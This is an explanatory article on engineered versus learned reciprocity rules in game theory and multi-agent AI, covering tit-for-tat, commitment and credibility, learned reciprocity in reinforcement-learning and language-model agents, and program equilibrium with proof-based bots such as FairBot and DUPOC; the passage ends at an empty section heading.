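# Legibility and Verifiability of Engineered and Learned Reciprocity Rules

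## What are engineered and learned reciprocity rules?

A reciprocity rule is a way of choosing actions that makes an agent's cooperation depend on its partner's past or future behavior. For example, a shopkeeper might give credit only to customers who paid last time. In artificial agents, a rule is engineered if a designer wrote down the condition and the response, and learned if it exists only as the trained parameters of a model. A hybrid rule is written by hand but calls on learned components.

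Whether an agent follows an engineered or a learned rule matters to its partner and its overseer. The partner is the other agent or person in the interaction, who has separate interests and must decide whether cooperating is safe. The overseer is a developer, auditor or regulator who is responsible for the agent but does not play against it. Both want to know what the agent will do, and researchers disagree about whether an engineered rule makes that easier to predict than a learned one.

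### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Most work on reciprocity starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | player 0, partner 5 |
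| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each, which is still less than they would get by cooperating.

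Repeating the game helps cooperation, but only if the players don't know when it will end. In a known last round, defecting can't affect later play, so both players defect. Because they expect this, they also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In an open-ended game, cooperation depends on how much the next round counts. Axelrod measures this with a discount factor $w$ between 0 and 1, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It reflects both the chance that the players never meet again and their preference for earlier payoffs. A payoff of 3 in every round is then worth $3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = 3/(1-w)$.

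Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose $w = 0.9$. Against tit-for-tat, a partner who always cooperates gets a total worth 30 points. One who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, which is worth 14. One who alternates between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, gets alternating scores of 5 and 0, worth about 26.3. Because tit-for-tat's response depends only on the partner's last move, Axelrod could show that if neither of these two patterns of defection beats steady cooperation, no other strategy does. Cooperation is a best reply as long as $w$ is at least 2/3. Below 2/3, alternating scores higher than constant cooperation, and below 1/2, constant defection does too.

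Axelrod also ran two computer tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated game against each other. The first drew 14 entries and the second more than 60. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat had the highest average score and won about 63% of the replays, but its success depended heavily on which strategies it faced. When they combined the old entries with a modern library to make a field of 272 strategies, eleven of the top thirteen had been produced by automated training.

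### Clarity and the partner's understanding

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties: it is nice, provocable, forgiving and clear. Nice means that it is never the first to defect, provocable that it answers an uncalled-for defection by defecting, and forgiving that it resumes cooperating once the partner does.

Anyone can check a rule's niceness, provocability and forgiveness by studying the rule alone, but its clarity depends on how the partner interprets it. Axelrod argues that tit-for-tat benefits from being unexploitable only if the partner considers that it might meet such a player, recognises one when it does, and sees that cheating it is not worthwhile. Some of the cleverer tournament entries were unclear because they used probabilities in such a complicated way that opponents could not tell them from random play, and there is no point in cooperating with a player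 who does not respond. Unlike in chess, where confusing an opponent is an advantage, a confused partner in the prisoner's dilemma defects and both sides lose.

A short program is usually clear, but not always. Knight and colleagues, summarising Axelrod's properties, list "simple" where the book has "clear". The runner-up in the original second tournament, a rule known as Champion, shows the difference. It can be described in a sentence or two: cooperate for ten moves, play tit-for-tat for fifteen, then defect only if the partner has just defected, has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and loses a random draw. The program is hardly longer, but Knight and colleagues found that it never set its count of the partner's cooperative moves to zero, so a match could begin with a number left over from the previous one. It is unknown whether this affected the original results, but someone who had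 read only the description could have predicted the wrong move.

### Why "defect" stops being a single action

In the prisoner's dilemma, every move is labeled "cooperate" or "defect". Most situations that matter don't have such labels, and the standard way to study them is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent has observed to an action or to a probability for each action.

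Several such agents play Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and the players' actions, and a reward for each player. A value function $V_i(s, \pi_1, \pi_2)$ gives the discounted reward player $i$ can expect from state $s$ onwards if the two players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A Q function gives the same expectation when the first action is specified. Some reciprocating agents use these functions to estimate how much a partner gained by a move, or how much harm it did.

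Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, introduced a small Markov game called Coins that later researchers also used. Two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the pair's total falls by 1. The pair does best when each player collects only its own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin.

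The only actions in Coins are steps on a grid. A step to the left might lead to the player's own coin or to the partner's, and often nobody can tell which until several steps later. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, describe cooperation and defection in such games as "temporally extended policies". Copying the partner's last move, as tit-for-tat does, is therefore no use here. A reciprocity rule needs some way to judge whether a series of moves amounts to defection, and it has to respond with a series of moves as well.

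A crude test of whether a partner is cooperating can prevent cooperation. For one comparison, Lerer and Peysakhovich built a strict agent that checked each of its partner's moves against the move a trained cooperative policy would have made, and defected permanently after the first mismatch. In the game Coins, two unconditional cooperators averaged 68 points each. Two copies of the strict agent averaged 2, the same as two outright defectors, because the agent treated any departure from its own way of cooperating as defection.

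### From written rules to learned ones

Designers differ in how much of a reciprocity rule they leave to training. At one extreme, they write the entire rule themselves. Rapoport's tit-for-tat, which Knight and colleagues reprint, is essentially one line of Fortran that returns the partner's previous move.

Some reciprocity rules are hybrids, in which a written rule switches between learned policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one, then wrote a rule called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It switches from the cooperative policy to the selfish one for a while when the partner's estimated gains from cheating pass a threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer's consequentialist conditional cooperation instead bases the switch on the agent's own past rewards.

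In some cases, the designer writes only the aim and training finds the behaviour. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained imitator agents with an extra reward term equal to minus the squared difference between the imitator's "niceness" and its partner's, so being much kinder or much meaner than the partner reduces the imitator's reward. The formula is readable, but the resulting behaviour exists only in the network's parameters, which makes it a learned rule.

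In the most fully learned cases, nobody specifies a reciprocity rule. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave each agent a learning step that accounts for how its own policy will change the other agent's next learning step, and two such agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did without this special learning step. Their agents learned to cooperate by standard methods, playing half their games against other learners and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. The agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the random strategies, and also when they told the agents what kind of opponent they faced, so that the agents didn't have to infer it from play.

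Language models are harder to place on this range, because a person can write tit-for-tat as a plain-English prompt, but the model's interpretation of it is learned. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. The prompted model played something like tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in two games about dividing goods. Models trained with an algorithm related to Foerster's did better in those games, although two of the eight training runs settled into greedy play. The prompt is easy to read, but it is a much weaker guide to behaviour than Rapoport's line of Fortran.

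### Legibility, verifiability and commitment

People who argue for written rules tend to call them transparent, or trustworthy, and these words cover at least four different things.

Legibility is how accurately a given reader can predict an agent's behaviour, either by inspecting its code or a description of it, or by watching what it does in play. A claim about an agent's behaviour is verifiable if someone can check that it is true without having to trust the agent's owner. A commitment is a restriction on the agent's future behaviour that neither the agent nor its owner can easily undo.

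Tit-for-tat can have any one of these properties without having all of them. In Axelrod's analysis, players cannot make enforceable commitments and know nothing about each other except the history of their own game. Tit-for-tat is therefore legible there only to the extent that a player can infer it from the other's moves.

Observed play may not fully reveal a player's rule. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so neither can tell from the record whether the other is playing tit-for-tat, cooperating unconditionally, or ready to retaliate permanently after a single defection. A partner most needs to know how the rule responds to defection, which the source code would show immediately but play doesn't reveal until somebody defects.

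If the owner publishes the code, the rule is legible by inspection, but the partner has only the owner's word that this is the program running, and the owner can replace it later. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats credible commitment as a central difficulty even among agents that can read and simulate each other's programs, and cites work in which full transparency still led to unstable outcomes.

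A rule can also be verifiable without readable code. Suppose a small neural network is trained to play tit-for-tat, with no memory and a single input that takes one of three values: first round, partner cooperated, or partner defected. Most readers could not interpret its weights, but an auditor who confirmed that design and tested all three inputs would know everything the network would ever do. After submitting a program, a tournament entrant could not revise it during a match, so the entrant was committed to it even though no opponent could read it.

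*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes trained policies using banks of condition–action rules drawn from logs of their behaviour, and separates six properties that such a description might have. Passing the test for one property did not justify assuming another. In particular, the overlap between sets of rules gave no information about whether the policies behaved alike.

### The dispute

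A defender of engineered rules would first argue that they give partners a clear incentive to cooperate. A partner cooperates with a reciprocator because it expects cooperation in return, and it can expect this only if it understands the rule. Lerer and Peysakhovich count among tit-for-tat's merits that it is simple to explain to a partner and that, once one player commits to it, the other does best by cooperating. Engineered rules also help an overseer, who can read a threshold, ask why it has that value and change it. A written rule for switching between cooperation and defection also lets people prove things about an agent without running it. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, given exact policies and value estimates and a severe enough punishment, a partner does best by cooperating whenever their agent does.

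Foerster and colleagues criticise earlier agents because their reciprocity was "directly coded into the algorithm via heuristics, limiting their generality". Eccles and colleagues object that hand-coded switches choose between pure cooperation and pure defection, although real behaviour comes in degrees and the two extremes may not be well defined. They add that these designs handle only two players and need explicit knowledge of the other agent's rewards to train their policies. Someone who takes this view would add that the readable part of a hybrid rule is the easy part, since a trained network still judges what counts as defection.

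They would also say that an agent can be checked in ways other than reading it. Piche and colleagues froze one of their trained reciprocators and trained a new learner to exploit it for as much reward as possible. The learner ended up cooperating. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, the learner steadily exploited it. This is good evidence about one kind of attacker in two-player games, but it is weaker than a proof. Piche and colleagues note that they tested robustness by experiment and offer no worst-case guarantee.

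## Why would a partner need to read the rule?

A partner who cooperates under a reciprocity rule takes a risk first and is rewarded only later, so the rule can influence the partner's choice only through what the partner believes. The partner has to know what the rule prescribes and believe that the agent will follow it. Reading the rule gives the partner that knowledge and, defenders of engineered rules argue, helps the partner believe that the agent will follow it.

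### Schelling on commitment

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic account of why a commitment has to be believed. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more than $16,000 doesn't work, because the seller knows he would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, and the seller does best to accept his offer. But if the seller doesn't know about the bet or doesn't understand it, the buyer has given up his flexibility without improving his bargaining position.

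Schelling distinguishes threats from promises. A threat commits someone to an act that would hurt both sides, in order to deter the other from misbehaving. A promise commits someone not to cheat when cheating would pay. A player using tit-for-tat both threatens to defect after a defection and promises to cooperate after cooperation. In one of Schelling's example games, a player needs both, because a threat alone leaves the other player expecting to be cheated even if they comply.

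His advice on framing threats favours written rules. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out hurts both sides, so both will look for an excuse to drop it. A credible threat therefore leaves little room for discretion and applies to visible acts, not intentions. In 1950, the US agency that ran Marshall Plan aid said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not set the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan lacked credibility. A written threshold avoids this problem if the partner can also see the quantity it applies to. If that quantity is a trained network's estimate of harm, the partner can do little more than those countries could to check whether the rule was followed.

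### How much belief does cooperation need?

With Axelrod's payoffs, a partner who knows that the agent plays tit-for-tat does best to cooperate as long as the discount factor $w$ is at least 2/3. Now suppose the partner is unsure. It believes with probability $p$ that the agent plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise that the agent always defects. The first round settles the matter, because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and the defector doesn't. The partner only has to decide how to open, and it can adapt afterwards. With $w = 0.9$, its totals are:

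| Partner's opening move | Agent plays tit-for-tat | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 30 | 9 |
| **Defect** | 29.3 | 10 |

The 29.3 comes from defecting once for 5 points, accepting the retaliation for 0, and cooperating from then on. Opening with cooperation is better only if $30p + 9(1-p)$ is at least $29.3p + 10(1-p)$, which requires $p$ to be at least about 0.59. For any discount factor $w$ of 2/3 or more, the condition is $p \ge 1/(3w-1)$. At $w = 2/3$ the partner has to be certain that it faces tit-for-tat, and even an almost perfectly patient partner has to give tit-for-tat a probability of at least 1/2.

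An agent that really plays tit-for-tat gets 30 points if its partner opens with cooperation, but 28.8 if the partner opens with defection and then makes amends. The agent follows the same rule in both cases, so it loses the 1.2 points because the partner didn't believe it. This loss is small for a long game, because the partner finds out the truth after one round.

The harsher a reciprocity rule is, the less confident a partner must be that it faces that rule before it should cooperate. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects forever. If a partner is unsure whether it faces grim trigger or constant defection, opening with defection earns it only 14 points against grim trigger, and cooperation is the better opening once the probability $p$ of facing grim trigger reaches 1/17, or about 0.06. Tit-for-tat lets a partner recover from a first defection with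 little loss, so a doubtful partner has less reason to risk cooperating, and a forgiving rule therefore benefits more from being legible.

Experiments with people suggest that this kind of doubt affects cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and about 157,000 choices. They found that people often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium, and that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains worthwhile under considerable uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

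Players can remain uncertain about a partner's rule even after many games. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players in each round how likely the other was to cooperate. In games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, players were fairly accurate overall but too pessimistic at the start. They also continued to disagree about which strategies others used, and most chose a strategy that made sense given their own beliefs. Experience did little to correct these beliefs because the histories that would distinguish the common strategies rarely occur. This is some of the best evidence for reading a rule instead of inferring it from play.

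### Would the agent carry out its threat?

Writers often call tit-for-tat an equilibrium without saying which kind. If both players are patient enough, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can score more by switching strategy alone. But a Nash equilibrium doesn't require that a player would want to retaliate if the other defected. Subgame perfect equilibrium is stricter and does require this, because each strategy must be a best reply after every possible history, including those the players would never produce by following their strategies.

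Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose $w = 0.9$ and one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake. If the victim follows the rule and retaliates, the two take turns defecting from then on, and the victim's future payoff is 26.3 points. If the victim lets the mistake pass, both go back to cooperating and its future payoff is 30 points. A player who cares only about its score would therefore not carry out the threat.

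Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the exact conditions under which tit-for-tat is subgame perfect. With Axelrod's payoffs, players are willing both to cooperate and to punish a lone defection only if the discount factor is exactly 2/3. They are willing to follow the rule after other histories, such as one in which both have just defected, only if it is exactly 1/4. No discount factor meets both conditions. With some other payoffs, a single discount factor meets both, which is why Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* calls this a knife-edge case.

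Kalai and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if one player's rule depends only on the other player's past moves, permanent defection by both is the only subgame perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in the other player's discount factor.

This supports engineered rules, but only if they are also commitments. A fixed program retaliates whether or not retaliation benefits its owner, which a player free to reconsider can't credibly promise to do. If the owner can step in after a defection and restore cooperation, the partner has reason to expect the owner to do so.

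A second weakness is that reading the rule gives a partner a reason to cooperate but not to reciprocate. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30 points, the same as playing tit-for-tat. One side could therefore drift into unconditional cooperation without any visible change in play, and a less friendly partner could then exploit it.

### What reading leaves open

A partner who can read a rule can predict what the agent will do, but being able to read the rule doesn't bind anyone to it. Even in Schelling's example, the seller could undo the buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threatening otherwise to accept $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. An agent's owner can often simply replace the program after the partner has read it. Preventing this takes a separate device, such as hardware that attests to the software it is running.

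A partner can also misread the rule. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) studied games in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move with slight noise. He found that even a little noise eliminates the advantage of moving first, because a follower who is already certain what the leader will do dismisses any contrary signal as an error. The leader then gains nothing by committing to a move it wouldn't have chosen in secret. Similarly, a partner certain that an agent runs tit-for-tat might dismiss a suspicious line of code as its own misreading, and the agent's owner could exploit that.

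This result is probably too pessimistic. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* showed that it depends on players never randomising. If they can randomise and the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reported an experiment on a similar game at four levels of signal quality and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

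The effort of reading a rule may be a more serious problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, proved that in many standard games, if observing the leader's move lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. A follower who is sure of the leader's move has no reason to look, and once the leader knows this, it has no reason to keep to the commitment. These games involve single moves, not reciprocity rules, but the same incentives apply to a partner deciding whether to audit a program, and they favour rules that take very little effort to read.

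Even a partner who knows the rule may respond badly to it. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told people that they were playing against a computer that followed grim trigger, which removed any doubt about the other player's strategy and any concern for its welfare. Only 1–3% of people played exactly as rational choice theory predicts in all their games, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. The knowledge was still of some use, since people in an earlier version of the study (Duffy et al., 2021) cooperated more in the first round when the game was more likely to continue. But some later defected after cooperating, and others tried cooperating after they had defected, which is pointless against grim trigger. A software partner could calculate the best reply and avoid these mistakes, so the finding is mainly evidence against relying on published rules to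 guide people.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä defines commitment ability as the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's own model. On this definition, commitment depends as much on the partner's understanding as on the agent's design. Leskelä warns that a partner who can interpret a complex agent's decisions may still be unable to simulate or verify them in a particular negotiation, especially if one side is much more capable than the other.

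### Trust without inspection

People rarely read each other's decision rules, yet they often cooperate. Reputation can substitute for reading the rule. Schelling notes that a firm or union that expects many other negotiations can pledge its reputation, because giving way in one would weaken it in the rest. This works only if others learn both what it said it would do and what it did, so it fails when the outcome is secret or impossible to observe.

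Reputation can even support cooperation that inspection would prevent. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, two players who know each other to be selfish defect in every round. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) showed that uncertainty about a player's options, motives or behaviour can change this. If there is some chance that an agent is a reciprocator, a selfish agent has a reason to imitate one for most of the game, because its first defection would reveal that it is selfish. A partner who could read the agent's program would know this from the start, and the cooperation would break down.

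Another substitute is to divide a large exchange into small ones. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks the full amount. If they split the gift into 100 instalments of $10,000, each can stop when the other does, so neither risks more than one instalment. Both are still tempted to cheat on a known final instalment, but the amount at stake is small, and future dealings may be worth more than the gain from cheating.

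Partly visible intentions can also support cooperation, even in a single encounter. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) models a player who intends to cooperate but suspects that others would notice a change of mind. Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$. The player expects the other to cooperate with probability $\beta$, and believes that if it switches to defection, the other will notice with probability $\alpha$ and defect too. The expected payoff is $\beta b - c$ from cooperating and $(1-\alpha)\beta b$ from defecting, so cooperation is rational if and only if $\alpha\beta b \ge c$.

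If the benefit is three times the cost and $\beta$ is 0.8, the player needs to believe it has about a 42% chance of being caught. If the benefit is ten times the cost, a 12.5% chance is enough. Partial legibility can therefore be enough when cooperation is valuable.

The model depends on what the player believes about detection, whether or not that belief is correct. In a shorter version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2016) cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They suggest that people learn to expect detection in everyday life and carry the belief into anonymous laboratory games, where it is arguably mistaken. Software agents lack this everyday experience, though a policy trained on human behaviour might pick up some of the same habits. An agent that estimates $\alpha$ accurately will expect detection only if something makes its intentions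 visible before the partner moves.

Partners can also rely on a third party. Leskelä describes an agent A that can't interpret agent C, but trusts agent B because the two share many components. If B trusts C because of their shared history, B can vouch for each to the other. This is a sketch of a possible arrangement, and it still depends on trust in B.

### When inspection matters most

The doubt calculation also gives the partner's gain from reading the code. Suppose reading is free and accurate, and the program does not change afterward. In the original game with $w = 0.9$, reading is most valuable when the partner is exactly undecided, at $p \approx 0.59$, where it raises the partner's expected total from 21.4 to 21.8. In a long game with small stakes, the partner learns almost as much from one round of play as from the code.

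Reading the rule matters most for large exchanges that the parties can't divide into small steps. Suppose that a partner loses 100 points by cooperating with a defector, instead of earning 0, and everything else stays the same. The partner now needs to be at least 86% confident before it opens with cooperation. At that level of confidence, reading the rule roughly doubles its expected total, from 13.5 to 27.3. If the parties can divide the exchange, they can avoid most of this risk without reading the rule.

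In a one-shot game, the partner has no earlier rounds from which to learn the agent's rule. If both players move at the same time, reading tit-for-tat's code doesn't help either. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the only round whatever the partner does, so the partner does best to defect whether or not it has read the code. To give the partner a reason to cooperate, the agent needs a rule that responds to the partner's program, which is the idea behind program equilibrium.

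If the partner moves first, the agent can promise to copy the partner's move. With Axelrod's payoffs, the partner should cooperate if it thinks the agent is at least one-third likely to keep the promise. If the partner believes the promise and the agent keeps it, the agent scores 3 instead of 1. But with no future rounds at stake, the agent could score 5 by breaking its promise, so the partner needs a binding commitment from the agent as well as a readable rule.

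When agents are anonymous, a partner can't rely on reputation, because an agent that cheats can come back under another name. Inspecting an agent's rule doesn't require knowing its history, so it is more useful among strangers. If agents make a thousand small trades in a second, a partner gets plenty of evidence about the other's rule, and may have more time to learn it by trial than to read it. But a single fast, irreversible transfer offers no earlier trades to learn from, so any inspection has to happen beforehand.

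## What can agents achieve by reading each other's programs?

An agent can reciprocate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only if its rule responds to its partner's program. Researchers study such rules in the program game, where each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and then makes the player's move.

Write $\text{run}(p, q)$ for the action that program $p$ takes after reading program $q$. If the players submit $p_1$ and $p_2$, player 1's payoff is

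$$U_1(p_1, p_2) = u_1\big(\text{run}(p_1, p_2),\ \text{run}(p_2, p_1)\big),$$

where $u_1$ is the payoff in the original game. The two programs are a program equilibrium if neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although others had described the same kind of game in the 1980s.

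Letting programs read each other's code adds cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If both programs always defect, neither player gains by changing only their own program.

### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

The earliest cooperative solution is a program that cooperates if its partner's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. With Axelrod's payoffs, two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects, so neither player gains by switching. CliqueBot punishes the partner's choice of program in the same round, whereas tit-for-tat needs a second round to punish a defection.

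CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so two versions that differ by a harmless rewrite defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist mentions an extra space, or writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect". A designer could add a list of acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues point out that someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

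Copy-matching doesn't require understanding what is being compared, so it works equally well on neural network weights. Two agents running the same release of a model could recognise each other this way, though training just one of them further would break the match.

The same trick supports outcomes that are much less fair than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each gets at least what they could secure while the others tried to punish them. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, the first player gets 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player can't do better by switching programs, because any other program triggers defection and earns at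 most 1. So even with fully readable programs, the designers have to agree on which equilibrium to play, and a tough bargainer can take most of the gains.

### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A more robust program would respond to what its partner's code does, regardless of how that code is written. It could do this by searching for a mathematical proof of a given statement about its partner. Checking a proof in a formal proof system is mechanical, so the program can test every string of characters up to some length to see whether it is a valid proof of the statement.

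The simplest such program looks for a proof of "if this program cooperates, its partner cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. Against its own copy, both halves of the statement describe the same behavior, so the proof is short. If the copy has an extra space or a reordered condition, the proof is only a little longer. The program is also safe from exploitation, because it cooperates only after proving that its partner will cooperate if it does.

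The better-known version leaves out the condition. FairBot, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its partner cooperates with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a limited search, called DUPOC for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

1. Search through all proofs of up to $k$ characters for one showing that the partner cooperates with this program.
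2. If the search finds one, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

A partner can't exploit DUPOC as long as the proof system proves only true statements. But it isn't obvious what two copies of DUPOC do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and this circularity makes it look as though neither search could succeed. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the copies would do, and after a few minutes' discussion around 95% predicted defection.

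If $k$ is large enough, both copies cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove the statement "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$ itself. Usually this is no help, because a proof system can't show in general that whatever it proves is true. But when $P$ is the statement "both programs cooperate", the system can prove the required statement from the programs' own code.

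1. Suppose there is a short enough proof of $P$. Each program would then find a proof that its partner cooperates, so each would cooperate, and $P$ would be true.
2. This reasoning uses only the programs' code, so the proof system can carry it out too. It can therefore prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $P$.
4. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

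The theorem's proof avoids an endless regress by using a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to itself: "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$ is true". Suppose $\Psi$ is provable. The system can then also prove that $\Psi$ is provable, since checking a proof is a calculation. From $\Psi$ and the fact that it is provable, the system can derive $P$, so $P$ is provable and, by step 2, true. This shows that if $\Psi$ is provable, $P$ is true, which is what $\Psi$ states. So the system has proved $\Psi$, and $P$ follows.

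Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extended Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length. Two programs with different limits can still cooperate if both limits are high enough. Barasz and colleagues showed that FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do some that use different proof systems. Critch and colleagues describe a randomized program that looks for a proof that its partner cooperates with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability $q$. When two copies play each other, both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$, which is 90% if $q$ is 0.95.

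The argument also works if "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its partner defects. For large $k$, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though the rule appears more generous than DUPOC. Each copy finds a proof that the other defects for the same reason that each copy of DUPOC finds a proof that the other cooperates.

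FairBot also permits the drift into unconditional cooperation described earlier. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner both cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and its own copies but exploits unconditional cooperators.

### Checking the theory by computer

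Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. The two programs are mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. If so, DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Symmetry alone didn't settle the question, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker, so a statement might have a short proof while its mirror image has only a long one.

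Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question by building a proof system in which the two actions stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but the axioms don't specify which is which. Swapping the actions turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image therefore always make opposite moves against each other, and DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit $k$. A less symmetrical proof system would need a separate argument.

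They also formalised the theory in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The work took about two months, and language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and Lean checked every proof, so nobody has to trust the models' reasoning. About 96,000 lines went on a single step, showing that the proof system can verify its own proofs without making them too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version of this result.

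Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs have to be. The problem arises when a partner cooperates only because its own search found nothing. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove that the search fails, but that proof may be longer than DUPOC's limit, so DUPOC might defect against a partner that was going to cooperate. PrudentBot has the same problem once its search is limited, and it isn't known whether it would cooperate even with a copy of itself.

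The project also found a mistake that matters for the dispute over legibility. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if this program cooperates, its partner defects". As an easy exercise, they asked what happens when it meets an unconditional cooperator, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, the program defects against everyone. If it is provable that the program defects, then "if this program cooperates, its partner defects" is also provable, because its first half is false. The program would find that proof and defect. Its defection therefore follows from the provability of its defection, and by Löb's theorem this makes its defection provable. The code is only a few lines long and was misread by the people who wrote it, which shows that short, public source code can be illegible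 even to experts.

A cooperative equilibrium is also of little use if agents don't reach it. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations choosing among eight programs, with more successful programs becoming more common. Every population reached full cooperation, as did 97.5% of populations choosing among ten programs. Cooperation also survived when transparency was partial but above a threshold. But *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other didn't learn to cooperate. The results may differ because the simulated populations only had to select from finished programs, several of them designed to reciprocate, while the learners had to discover reciprocity.

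### Simulating the partner

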